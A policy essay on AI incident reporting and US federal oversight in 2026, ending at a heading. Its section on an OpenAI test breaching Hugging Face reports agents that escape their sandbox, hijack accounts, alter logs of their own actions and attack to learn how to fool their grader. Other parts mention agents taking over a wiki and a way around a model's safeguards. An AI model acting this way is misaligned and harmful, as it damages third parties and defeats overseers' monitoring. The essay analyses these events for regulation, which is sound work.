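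Kevin Frazier makes a more serious objection in Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation. He argues that a farmer can build separate pig pens to meet California's rules, but a developer cannot afford to train a separate frontier model for each state, so one state's rules on training would affect users everywhere. This objection is weak against the present laws, which require documents, reports and audits and leave training to the developer, but it would be much stronger against California's November proposals. If California and New York required different safety properties, a developer might have to satisfy both states in the same model or withdraw from one of them.

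All three laws let a developer follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's own if the state accepts the federal rule as at least equally strict. New York would still require a copy of each report, and Illinois would accept a federal rule only if it also required independent audits. These conditions are reasonable because a state that gave up its own reports entirely could end up with less information than before. Congress could settle the matter by passing a national law, but a good set of state rules is better than having no rules in the meantime.

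The states would learn more if they pooled the reports they receive. New York's act lets its office pass confidential reports to other government bodies, and Narayan proposes doing this through a platform that financial regulators already use. If a model behaved strangely in one company's offices in New York and another's in California, officials in each state might see only an isolated event, while officials who could read both reports would be more likely to notice that the companies had the same problem.

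## The 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents: which reporting duties applied

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. They copied private code and other data, but caused no known physical injury and little financial loss.

No release gate could have prevented the breach, because it happened during development and the model that carried out most of it was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Officials therefore had to rely on reporting duties. California concluded that its law did not require a report, but OpenAI notified the EU.

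### Who knew, and when

OpenAI had its first warning about six weeks before the main attack. Most of these dates come from its technical report of August 2026, as described by Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, and by The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
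| Late May | An OpenAI team notices that models in testing are reaching the open internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the evaluation can continue |
| 8–13 July | The main attack takes place |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a breach by an AI agent |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
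| 19 July | An OpenAI monitoring tool raises another alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face had found, stopped and announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. It had also contacted the FBI by then, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

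In September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that the agents had also hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and looked for vulnerabilities in the site as early as May.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices over six days and took no payment, according to their opening statement, which beSpacific reposted in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the models' written reasoning.

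Even this short investigation changed the explanation of the attack. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions to a test. The investigators found that the agents could already produce answers that would pass, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could make those answers look legitimate. Better protection of the solutions would therefore do little to stop a model that tries to deceive its grader.

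The investigators could not examine OpenAI's conduct. The terms of their investigation excluded the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its planned fixes. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that they also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. They therefore could not judge whether staff should have stopped the evaluation on 27 June, perhaps the most important question for a regulator.

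OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report by METR (2026) and Redwood, although both groups could describe the scope and terms of their work. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

### Why California did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. It clearly fell outside three of the law's four categories of critical safety incident, because it injured nobody and did nothing close to $1 billion of damage. The fourth category, deception by a model, is harder to rule out:

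| What the law requires | Did the breach qualify? |
|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Probably, since the agents altered records of their own actions |
| This happened outside a test designed to provoke such deception | Probably, since the test measured hacking skill |
| The deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) doubted in July that the breach met all three conditions. They noted that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR and Redwood answered that question on 26 August, after Snow spoke, so the case for a mandatory report is stronger now than it was at the hearing.

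It is still difficult to tell whether the third condition was met. Hundreds of agents attacked a real company for days without human direction, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks. But OpenAI could reply that stealing code is far less serious than killing 50 people. The underlying problem, according to Arnold and Llerena, is that officials often need the details of an incident to decide whether a company had to report it. SB 53 gives them no way to get those details before deciding.

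New York's and Illinois's laws use the same definition, so they would have led to the same argument, but neither state's reporting duty was in effect in July. New York's original bill would have been more likely to cover the breach. It required reports even of events that only had the potential for serious harm, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*.

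A shorter deadline would have made little difference once OpenAI understood what had happened. If the 72 hours allowed in New York and Illinois had started on 20 July, the report would have been due on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public statement. The state laws also require little more than a date and a brief description, so an official report could have contained less than OpenAI's blog post.

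### Why the EU received one

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but it sets no fixed deadline. Whether this duty covered the breach depends on what kind of harm occurred and which model caused it.

The Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, but it does not specify whether copying private code counts as such harm. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, is clearer because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches as a separate category.

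Whether the duties covered the models involved is a harder question. The Next Web points out that the duties in Article 55 begin when a provider places a model on the market, and OpenAI never did so with the prototype that led the attack. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, also took part, and that gives the AI Office a stronger case that the duties applied. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that it had no duties under Article 55. That possibility fits Bastians and Herbosch's warning that future incidents may not be reportable.

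When the law is unclear, a company has good reason to report anyway. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A company that fails to file a required report, however, may now face a large fine.

OpenAI has not treated every incident this way. Its agents also took over a dormant German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, mostly unnoticed until outside researchers found them. OpenAI filed a report on this with the Commission, which would not say when it received it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The company filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, although it was in contact with the AI Office about it (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The Commission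 should publish examples of AI agent incidents that must be reported, since even a company already under scrutiny seems to be deciding case by case.

### Near misses and events inside the company

Zaheed Kara's September brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, makes seven recommendations for closing these gaps. Two would widen the duty to report to cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use.

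The events of May are a strong argument for requiring companies to report near misses. Suppose the law had required OpenAI to report within 15 days that models in testing had reached the open internet. If staff noticed this by 31 May, the report would have been due by 15 June, more than three weeks before the main attack. Officials could then have asked what OpenAI was doing about it and warned other companies to look for unusual activity. A report would not have guaranteed a better outcome, because California cannot suspend a model, and OpenAI's own staff let the evaluation continue after a second alert.

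The main drawback is the number of reports, though the available figures suggest that officials could cope if reportable incidents were sensibly defined. In a study published in May 2026, METR documented 44 incidents at four leading developers in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. California alleges that OpenAI told state officials of more than 80 occasions when it lost control of its agents during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). A small expert office could read a few hundred reports a year, but not one for every forbidden command that a coding agent tried and the system blocked.

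Arnold and Llerena suggest basing the reporting duty on what would most change officials' understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced hacking ability or a failed safeguard. They would also let companies combine some reports and send them periodically. Periodic reports are a good idea, but a company would find it hard to predict what will surprise an official. A simpler rule would require companies to report promptly whenever an agent gains unauthorised access to a system outside its test environment, and to report each quarter how many attempts they blocked.

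The breach is also a reason for rules to cover models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI had turned off some protections to measure how well the models could hack. A rule that covered only released products would therefore miss some of the riskiest activity.

But a duty to report bad test results could lead companies to run fewer tests. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring a minimum amount of testing, so that a company cannot avoid reporting by skipping tests. Lawmakers could also keep exempting tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, if the effects stay inside the test.

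OpenAI itself has asked Congress for incident-reporting rules, including prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). This makes it hard to argue that such a duty would be too burdensome for the largest developers, although smaller ones might need simpler forms.

### Independent investigation

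Kara also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The EU does not require them, and METR and Redwood could investigate only because OpenAI agreed.

According to METR, investigators conducting a full investigation should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They would try to find out what in the training had produced the behaviour and whether the company's fixes would work. OpenAI's own report found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, and an outsider should be able to check claims like this.

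METR acknowledges that an outside investigation could take weeks or months. Few people outside the leading developers have the skills to do one, and broad access would expose trade secrets and perhaps dangerous abilities. These drawbacks are a good reason to investigate only the worst cases, but they don't justify letting the company choose the questions. In the Hugging Face case, outside investigators examined the agents' behaviour, but only OpenAI examined the company's own conduct.

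A public body could set the scope instead. CSET has proposed an independent AI incident investigation agency. It would need the power to demand evidence and enough money to compete with AI companies for staff. Until it had both, a regulator could appoint a group such as METR and let that group decide what to examine.

### Tracing agents and keeping records

When Hugging Face announced the breach, it did not know which model had carried it out, according to *The Courtesy Regime* by harmoniousdiscourse. OpenAI took four more days to trace the attack to its own agents. Until then, Hugging Face could not ask the right company for help, and officials could not tell who had to report the breach.

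Kara therefore recommends more reliable attribution, the ability to connect an action to a particular agent and its developer. A developer could, for example, give each agent an identifier and record which outside systems it contacts. The victim could then ask developers to search their records for the time of the attack. This would help most when an agent misbehaves by accident, and much less against criminals who run an open-weight model on their own computers. An agent that steals someone's account could also appear to be that person. If the identifiers also covered customers' agents, they could reveal what ordinary users were doing.

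Investigators also need companies to preserve their records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that companies keep activity logs, system documentation, and information about the tools an agent used. Kara wants the rules to specify which data developers must preserve. After the breach, 15 states had to write to OpenAI to tell it to keep its documents, a step that a standing rule would have made unnecessary.

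Ordinary logs may not be enough, because the agents changed records of their own activity. Developers should store a copy of the logs where agents cannot alter it. They should also keep the models involved. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its prototype and restricted researchers' access to it, which is safer than leaving it in use and better for an investigation than deleting it.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make companies publish their agents' records. Publication would let many researchers study an incident, but others could also learn from the records how to repeat the attack. Giving the records to an investigator in confidence would keep most of the benefit with much less danger.

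### Protection for early, candid reports

A company that reports a failure gives regulators and victims evidence they can use against it. Kara suggests testing safe harbours, which would limit the legal consequences for companies that report early and candidly. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also supports liability protection, together with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

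On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, ignored signs that they had escaped, and deceived the public. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and heavily edited messages. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations, and dealt constructively with the attorney general's office.

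A lawyer at another AI company could read that lawsuit and advise the company to say as little as possible. Legal protection for companies that report incidents would give lawyers less reason to advise this, but broad protection would be unfair to victims. If an agent destroyed a small company's records, the agent's developer should still have to pay for the loss, even if it reported the incident promptly.

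The law could solve this by barring officials from using a prompt and complete report as evidence for a fine. Officials could still penalise recklessness they proved with other evidence, and victims could still claim compensation. A company that left out an important fact would lose the protection. Cruise would not have qualified after its driverless car dragged a pedestrian, because its first reports omitted the dragging.

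### Making sure that something changes

OpenAI's staff saw warnings in May and June, but the evaluation continued. Kara's last recommendation is that developers should have to plan how to fix a failure, regulators should check that they carried out the plan, and other companies should learn from the failure.

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) reports that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standard corrective actions. For AI agents, one such action might be to pause all similar tests until someone finds out how an agent reached the internet. Unnecessary pauses would slow research. Officials may not know enough to judge a technical fix, but they could still ask the company to rerun the failed test and show that the result had changed.

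Sharing lessons between companies takes less effort. Leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, already have a voluntary agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of its use unclear. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which their systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations, so a warning from one developer might well have helped the others.

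### What aviation does differently

Airlines learned the value of sharing such warnings from a crash. In December 1974, a Trans World Airlines jet hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching an airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

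The United States responded with a confidential reporting system for near misses, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes names before it shares a report, and it has no power to punish anyone. The Federal Aviation Administration can impose penalties, but it usually waives them for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. The system has received more than two million reports, recently about 100,000 a year.

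A different body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates the causes of accidents and makes recommendations, but it cannot fine an airline or change the rules. Such a body can still have a large effect if people trust its findings. Recipients have acted on roughly four in five of the more than 15,000 recommendations the board has issued since 1967.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) groups frontier AI with aviation and civilian nuclear power because failures in each could threaten national security. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws lessons from nine safety-critical industries, including that voluntary reporting channels are valuable alongside compulsory ones. However, some practices that work in aviation would be hard to copy for AI.

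Confidentiality may be harder to protect in AI than in aviation. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so an unnamed report could come from almost any of them. Only a few companies train frontier models, so readers might immediately identify the company from a description of an unusual incident.

Pilots also usually know when they have nearly crashed, whereas OpenAI took about a week to learn that its agents had broken into another company. A confidential reporting system would therefore miss many AI incidents, even if it protected the people who used it well. Lessons about an aircraft type stay useful for years because the type may fly for decades. An AI developer may replace a model within months, so incident reports would have to describe how the company trained and supervised the model, since those practices can carry over to the next one.

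If a developer keeps a model and its test environment, investigators can repeat the test many times and change one condition at a time. This gives them an advantage over air crash investigators, who cannot fly the crashed aircraft again.

A confidential channel for individual employees is the part of aviation's system most worth copying. With such a channel, an OpenAI engineer who disagreed with the decision to continue on 27 June could have told an outside body. California's protections for employees mostly concern violations of the law and specific dangers to the public, and an engineer might not know whether a strange test result qualified as either.

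### What public databases collect

Several organisations already record AI incidents, but most start from public information. The OECD published a common reporting framework in early 2025 so that countries could describe incidents in the same way. It has 29 fields, seven of them compulsory, for details such as the harm, the people affected, the industry and the AI system's task. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) explains that the framework is meant to support both mandatory and voluntary reports through the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor.

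A common form would let officials combine records from different countries. At present, a French report about "serious harm to property" and a Californian one about "loss of control" might describe the same behaviour without anyone noticing. But the OECD framework does not itself require any company to report.

The OECD's monitor automatically searches news articles for incidents, while volunteers submit cases to the AI Incident Database and editors review them. CSET (2025) found that the few independent databases rely mainly on reports in the popular, trade and academic press. Their contents therefore depend on what journalists notice and consider interesting. Hiring software that quietly rejects older applicants is less likely to appear than a chatbot that insults a celebrity. A rise in entries could mean that AI is causing more harm, that more people are using it, or that newspapers have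 become more interested in it.

The databases are probably weakest on incidents inside AI companies. METR could count its 44 cases because four developers gave it non-public information, and California says OpenAI has refused to provide details of all the incidents it knows about. Researchers need official reports to fill this gap, because counting news stories more carefully cannot. Regulators should publish annual totals and anonymised case summaries in the OECD's format. The summaries should be detailed enough for another developer to check whether its own agents could do the same thing.

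## The US federal government in 2026: voluntary review and an export-control order

No federal law requires an American developer to get permission before releasing an AI model, so in 2026 the Trump administration used voluntary measures and export controls. An executive order in June invited developers to let officials test their most capable models before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, and Anthropic then shut down both for every customer. In September, six companies signed a voluntary safety accord with the president.

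Some critics argue that these steps add up to a licensing system, although Trump's order expressly avoids creating one.

### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, and the government published it three days later as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Much of it is about defending government computers. Section 3, on frontier models, gave officials 60 days to set up a classified test and a voluntary review.

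The test measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". Officials choose a threshold, and a model above it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying agency, makes the decision and must consult the National Cyber Director and other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

This threshold depends on what a model can do, so it can capture improvements that the training-compute thresholds in the EU and California miss. But it covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

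Under the voluntary review, a developer can do three things:

- ask whether a model it is developing counts as a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners

Trusted partners, which might include companies that run critical infrastructure, get a model early so that they can strengthen their defences before everyone else has it. Under the order's text, the 30 days for review come before the release to partners, and the order sets no minimum time between that release and the public one. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) instead describes the review as lasting up to a month before public release. A May draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days. The shorter period delays developers less but gives officials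 less time to find problems.

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause limits only what officials can do under that section, so they keep whatever powers other laws give them. Another clause prevents companies from using the order as grounds to sue the government.

The order sets up a clearinghouse that coordinates the repair of software flaws, but it does not require developers to report incidents, even if a developer's agent breaks into another company. It also gives officials no instructions for cases where a review finds a serious danger and the developer plans to release the model anyway.

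In July, the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, published *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which identifies other gaps. According to the report, the review could miss dangerous models if major developers stay out, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short. The order also provides no new funding. If agencies collect sensitive details about the most capable models, hackers will have a reason to attack those agencies.

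### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government restricted two of Anthropic's models before the voluntary review was ready:

| Date in June 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the executive order |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars access by foreign nationals, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the department's letter |
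| 26 June | The department lets specific trusted partners use the restricted technology |
| 30 June | The department lifts the restrictions |

Anthropic had announced an earlier Mythos model in April, and that model's hacking ability led to the executive order. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were two versions of a newer model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse, and gave a limited group access to Mythos 5 with some of those safeguards removed.

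The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model in the United States or abroad. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

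Blocking only foreigners would have been very hard for Anthropic to do quickly. Many customers build a model into their own software, so a request that appears to come from an American company may come from its engineer in India, or from a program acting for that engineer. Facing possible criminal penalties, Anthropic turned both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

Two weeks later, the department allowed a release to specific trusted partners, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). After reviewing the security concerns, it lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). By then, the public had been without Fable 5 for 18 days.

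### Using export law against an online model

Export controls normally stop companies from sending sensitive goods or technology abroad without a licence. They can also apply inside the United States, because giving controlled technology to a foreign national there may count as a "deemed export". The order could therefore cover a Canadian engineer in San Francisco.

The department sent an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. It did not write a public rule for all models of a certain kind. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the export regulations let the department's Bureau of Industry and Security impose a licence requirement by notifying a company. According to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department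 Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that a hostile country's military could use the technology for intelligence, and warned of criminal and civil penalties.

The bureau can issue such letters quickly because few people have to agree to them. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but Under Secretary Kessler, who heads the bureau, said it does not need their formal approval for an "is informed" letter, S&P Global reported. This speed helps in an emergency, but it also means that fewer experts check the reasoning. Representative Pramila Jayapal worried that the government was enforcing the rules ad hoc.

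It is also unclear whether the law covers chatbots. A Harvard Law Review blog essay discusses whether a company has exported anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and gets a reply, since the model's parameters stay on the company's servers and only the reply is sent to the user. If a reply counts as an export, the department has power over almost any advanced model that foreigners use online, but if it doesn't, the department may have exceeded its authority. The order ended within three weeks, which probably left the question open.

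Even if the order was lawful, export control was a poor tool for this problem because it separates users by nationality, while the danger depends on what they do. Under the letter, an American criminal could have kept access that a British hospital would have lost. American criminals lost access only because Anthropic shut the models down for everyone. A power designed for AI could have let officials suspend only the risky functions, much as California barred Waymo from freeways but not from city streets.

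### The arguments for and against the order

The government's best argument is that it had to act before it could be certain. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by an export attorney, explains that if officials believed foreigners could use a flaw in the safeguards to get dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious choice was to stop access first and settle the technical questions later. The attorney finds this persuasive. Customers lose some days of work if the suspension is a mistake, while a successful attack on a hospital or power grid could do irreversible damage.

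Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same results without anyone bypassing a safeguard. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had helped it test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and none had found a method that defeated them broadly. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet make safeguards that nobody can bypass, and that if any narrow weakness justified a recall, new releases would essentially stop across the industry.

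The comparison with other models is a strong point if it is accurate, because removing one product does little good when competitors offer the same ability. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in describing the weakness as minor, and officials may have had classified evidence they did not share. The quick end to the restrictions does not show whether the danger was real, since officials would have lifted them whether they had overreacted at first or Anthropic had dealt with a real danger.

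Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block a model, but it wanted Congress to create a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Under such a process, officials could still suspend a model immediately, as long as they gave the developer written reasons within a day or two and then justified the suspension to an independent reviewer.

California's rules for driverless cars show how this might work. The DMV can restrict a company immediately, but must hold a hearing within 21 days of the company's request. If Anthropic had requested a hearing on 12 June under the same rule, the government could have waited until 3 July, three days after the restrictions ended. A one-week limit would be better for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

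### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

For OpenAI's next release, the government made its request before the launch. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. It said officials had asked for the limited launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, cites this episode to support its claim that the review is no longer voluntary.

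When OpenAI held back GPT-5.6, officials had not finished the framework meant to govern such reviews. Their deadline was 1 August. On 4 August, the White House went through a draft with the industry. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft and several smaller companies also took part.

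The administration reportedly completed the framework that month but has kept it private. Fortune reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. Nolan reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) that some smaller developers objected. Several senators wrote to the administration to ask for information.

The government has good reasons to keep the test questions secret. Developers could train their models on published questions, and foreign governments could learn which abilities worry the NSA most. But the government could explain the procedure, including who may ask for a review, how long it takes and how a company can challenge the result, without revealing anything about hacking. China's internet regulator keeps its test questions private, but companies there can read the national standard and its pass marks.

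Secret rules are hardest on small companies. OpenAI can send people to a White House meeting, but an uninvited start-up cannot plan its launch around rules it has never seen. It would also be unable to tell investors whether the government could delay its only product.

There seems to be no public list of the models that officials have reviewed since August, so outsiders can't tell how many developers take part, how long the reviews last, or whether any have led a developer to change or delay a model. The government could publish yearly totals without naming companies.

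### The accord of 29 September

By September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a two-page safety accord at the White House.

The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft had attended the August meeting but was not among them. Mascellino describes the terms in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Each company should have:

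1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the controls too
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

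The companies also promised that their models would not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. The controls begin during training, so they could catch problems that a release gate would miss, such as when agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

But the accord is not legally binding. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding." The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law later.

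The accord may also change less than the ceremony suggested. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies had already taken or promised some of these steps. The board committee may be the most useful addition, because directors who have received a written warning will find it harder to claim later that they weren't told.

Trump, who had ordered agencies to stop using the words "artificial intelligence", then set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Gold, citing a State Department spokesman, reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026) that the task force first acted after a model Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications. By mid-October, the task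 force had started a 120-day clock for its work and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

That instruction could cover incidents that the states' laws miss, such as the visa applications, which probably did not count as a critical safety incident in California because nobody was hurt. But companies can follow it consistently only if they know which events to report and how soon. An engineer cannot tell from an official warning that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" whether to report 50 blocked attempts to reach the internet.

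### The December and January deadlines

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met representatives of the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists what they agreed:

| By | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and announce how and when it will introduce technical controls |
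| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to have independent directors check whether it is keeping to the accord |

The companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor who starts on 31 December may also have to wait a month for the standards they will use to judge the company. The auditor could use that month to study the company's systems and comment on the draft standards.

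The bigger problem is that each company seems free to write weak standards. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House called them "minimum internal standards". They are supposed to help companies monitor models in "critical areas", but Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that nobody has defined those areas and that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. The companies have promised to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, which might prevent large differences between them.

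The auditors report to a committee of the company's board, and the accord does not appear to require anyone to show the findings to the government or the public. Illinois, by contrast, will require a published summary of its audits starting in 2028. The task force could ask the six companies to publish a summary now, and a refusal would be informative.

### Is the federal system licensing in practice?

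The Center for American Progress accepts that no single federal step created a licensing system, but argues that the steps work together. In June, the government showed that it could take a company's best models offline without warning. Two weeks later, it asked OpenAI to limit a launch, and OpenAI agreed. The think tank argues that no developer could treat such a request as optional after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

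The Congressional Research Service describes the executive order as "stopping short of formal licensing". This account can be reconciled with the think tank's because the research service was explaining the order's text, while the think tank was mostly describing how officials and companies behaved. The research service also suggested that Congress consider how the Anthropic suspension might affect companies' willingness to comply.

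A comparison with an ordinary licence gives a mixed result:

| Feature of a licence | Federal practice in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Developers must apply before release | No, the order makes review voluntary |
| Release waits until officials agree | Yes for the broad launch of GPT-5.6, no for the first launch of Fable 5 |
| Officials can stop a product | Yes, at least through export controls |
| The public can read the criteria | No |
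| A rejected company has a published route of appeal | Apparently not |

The review of GPT-5.6 worked much like an approval gate. OpenAI wanted to release the model, held it back because officials asked, and launched it broadly after they agreed. The think tank's claim is therefore right about that case, but it is less convincing about the whole industry because it depends on two companies' experience within about a month. OpenAI may also have wanted good relations with the government for reasons unrelated to export controls. The best evidence against the claim would be a developer that refused a similar request, released its model and suffered no consequences, but no such case seems to be public.

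The system is probably best described as voluntary review backed by a threat. It has some of the worst features of licensing, because officials can delay a product without having to publish a standard, treat similar companies alike or explain a decision. It also protects the public less than a real licence would, since a developer that stays out of the review can release a dangerous model before the government has tested it.

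Defenders of the voluntary approach argue mainly that companies need room to innovate, including in safety, and that a quick agreement is better than waiting for a divided Congress. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told NPR that the accord tries to balance companies' freedom to innovate with regulation. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start."

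These are reasonable arguments for starting with voluntary commitments, but weak ones for relying on them. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that companies deserve "so much faith", given their recent hacking incidents. In the breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff had warnings but let the evaluation continue. A voluntary commitment would not have stopped them if they believed the test was under control.

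The voluntary approach also gives officials a lot of discretion, which they could abuse. The Center for American Progress notes that the Defense Department has been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and has tried to label it a "supply chain risk". It also raises the possibility that officials, who help choose the trusted partners, could give one political party early access to a model before an election. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

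None of this shows that officials punished Anthropic or favoured OpenAI. The think tank says that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But when officials keep both the rules and their reasons secret, outsiders may be unable to tell an honest decision from a corrupt one, so publishing the reasons would protect the government as well as the companies.

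Despite the argument over licensing, Anthropic and the think tank both accept that the government should sometimes be able to stop a model. The think tank wants Congress to grant that power for limited periods, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Some bills now before Congress would go further and make review compulsory.

### When a model improves after its review

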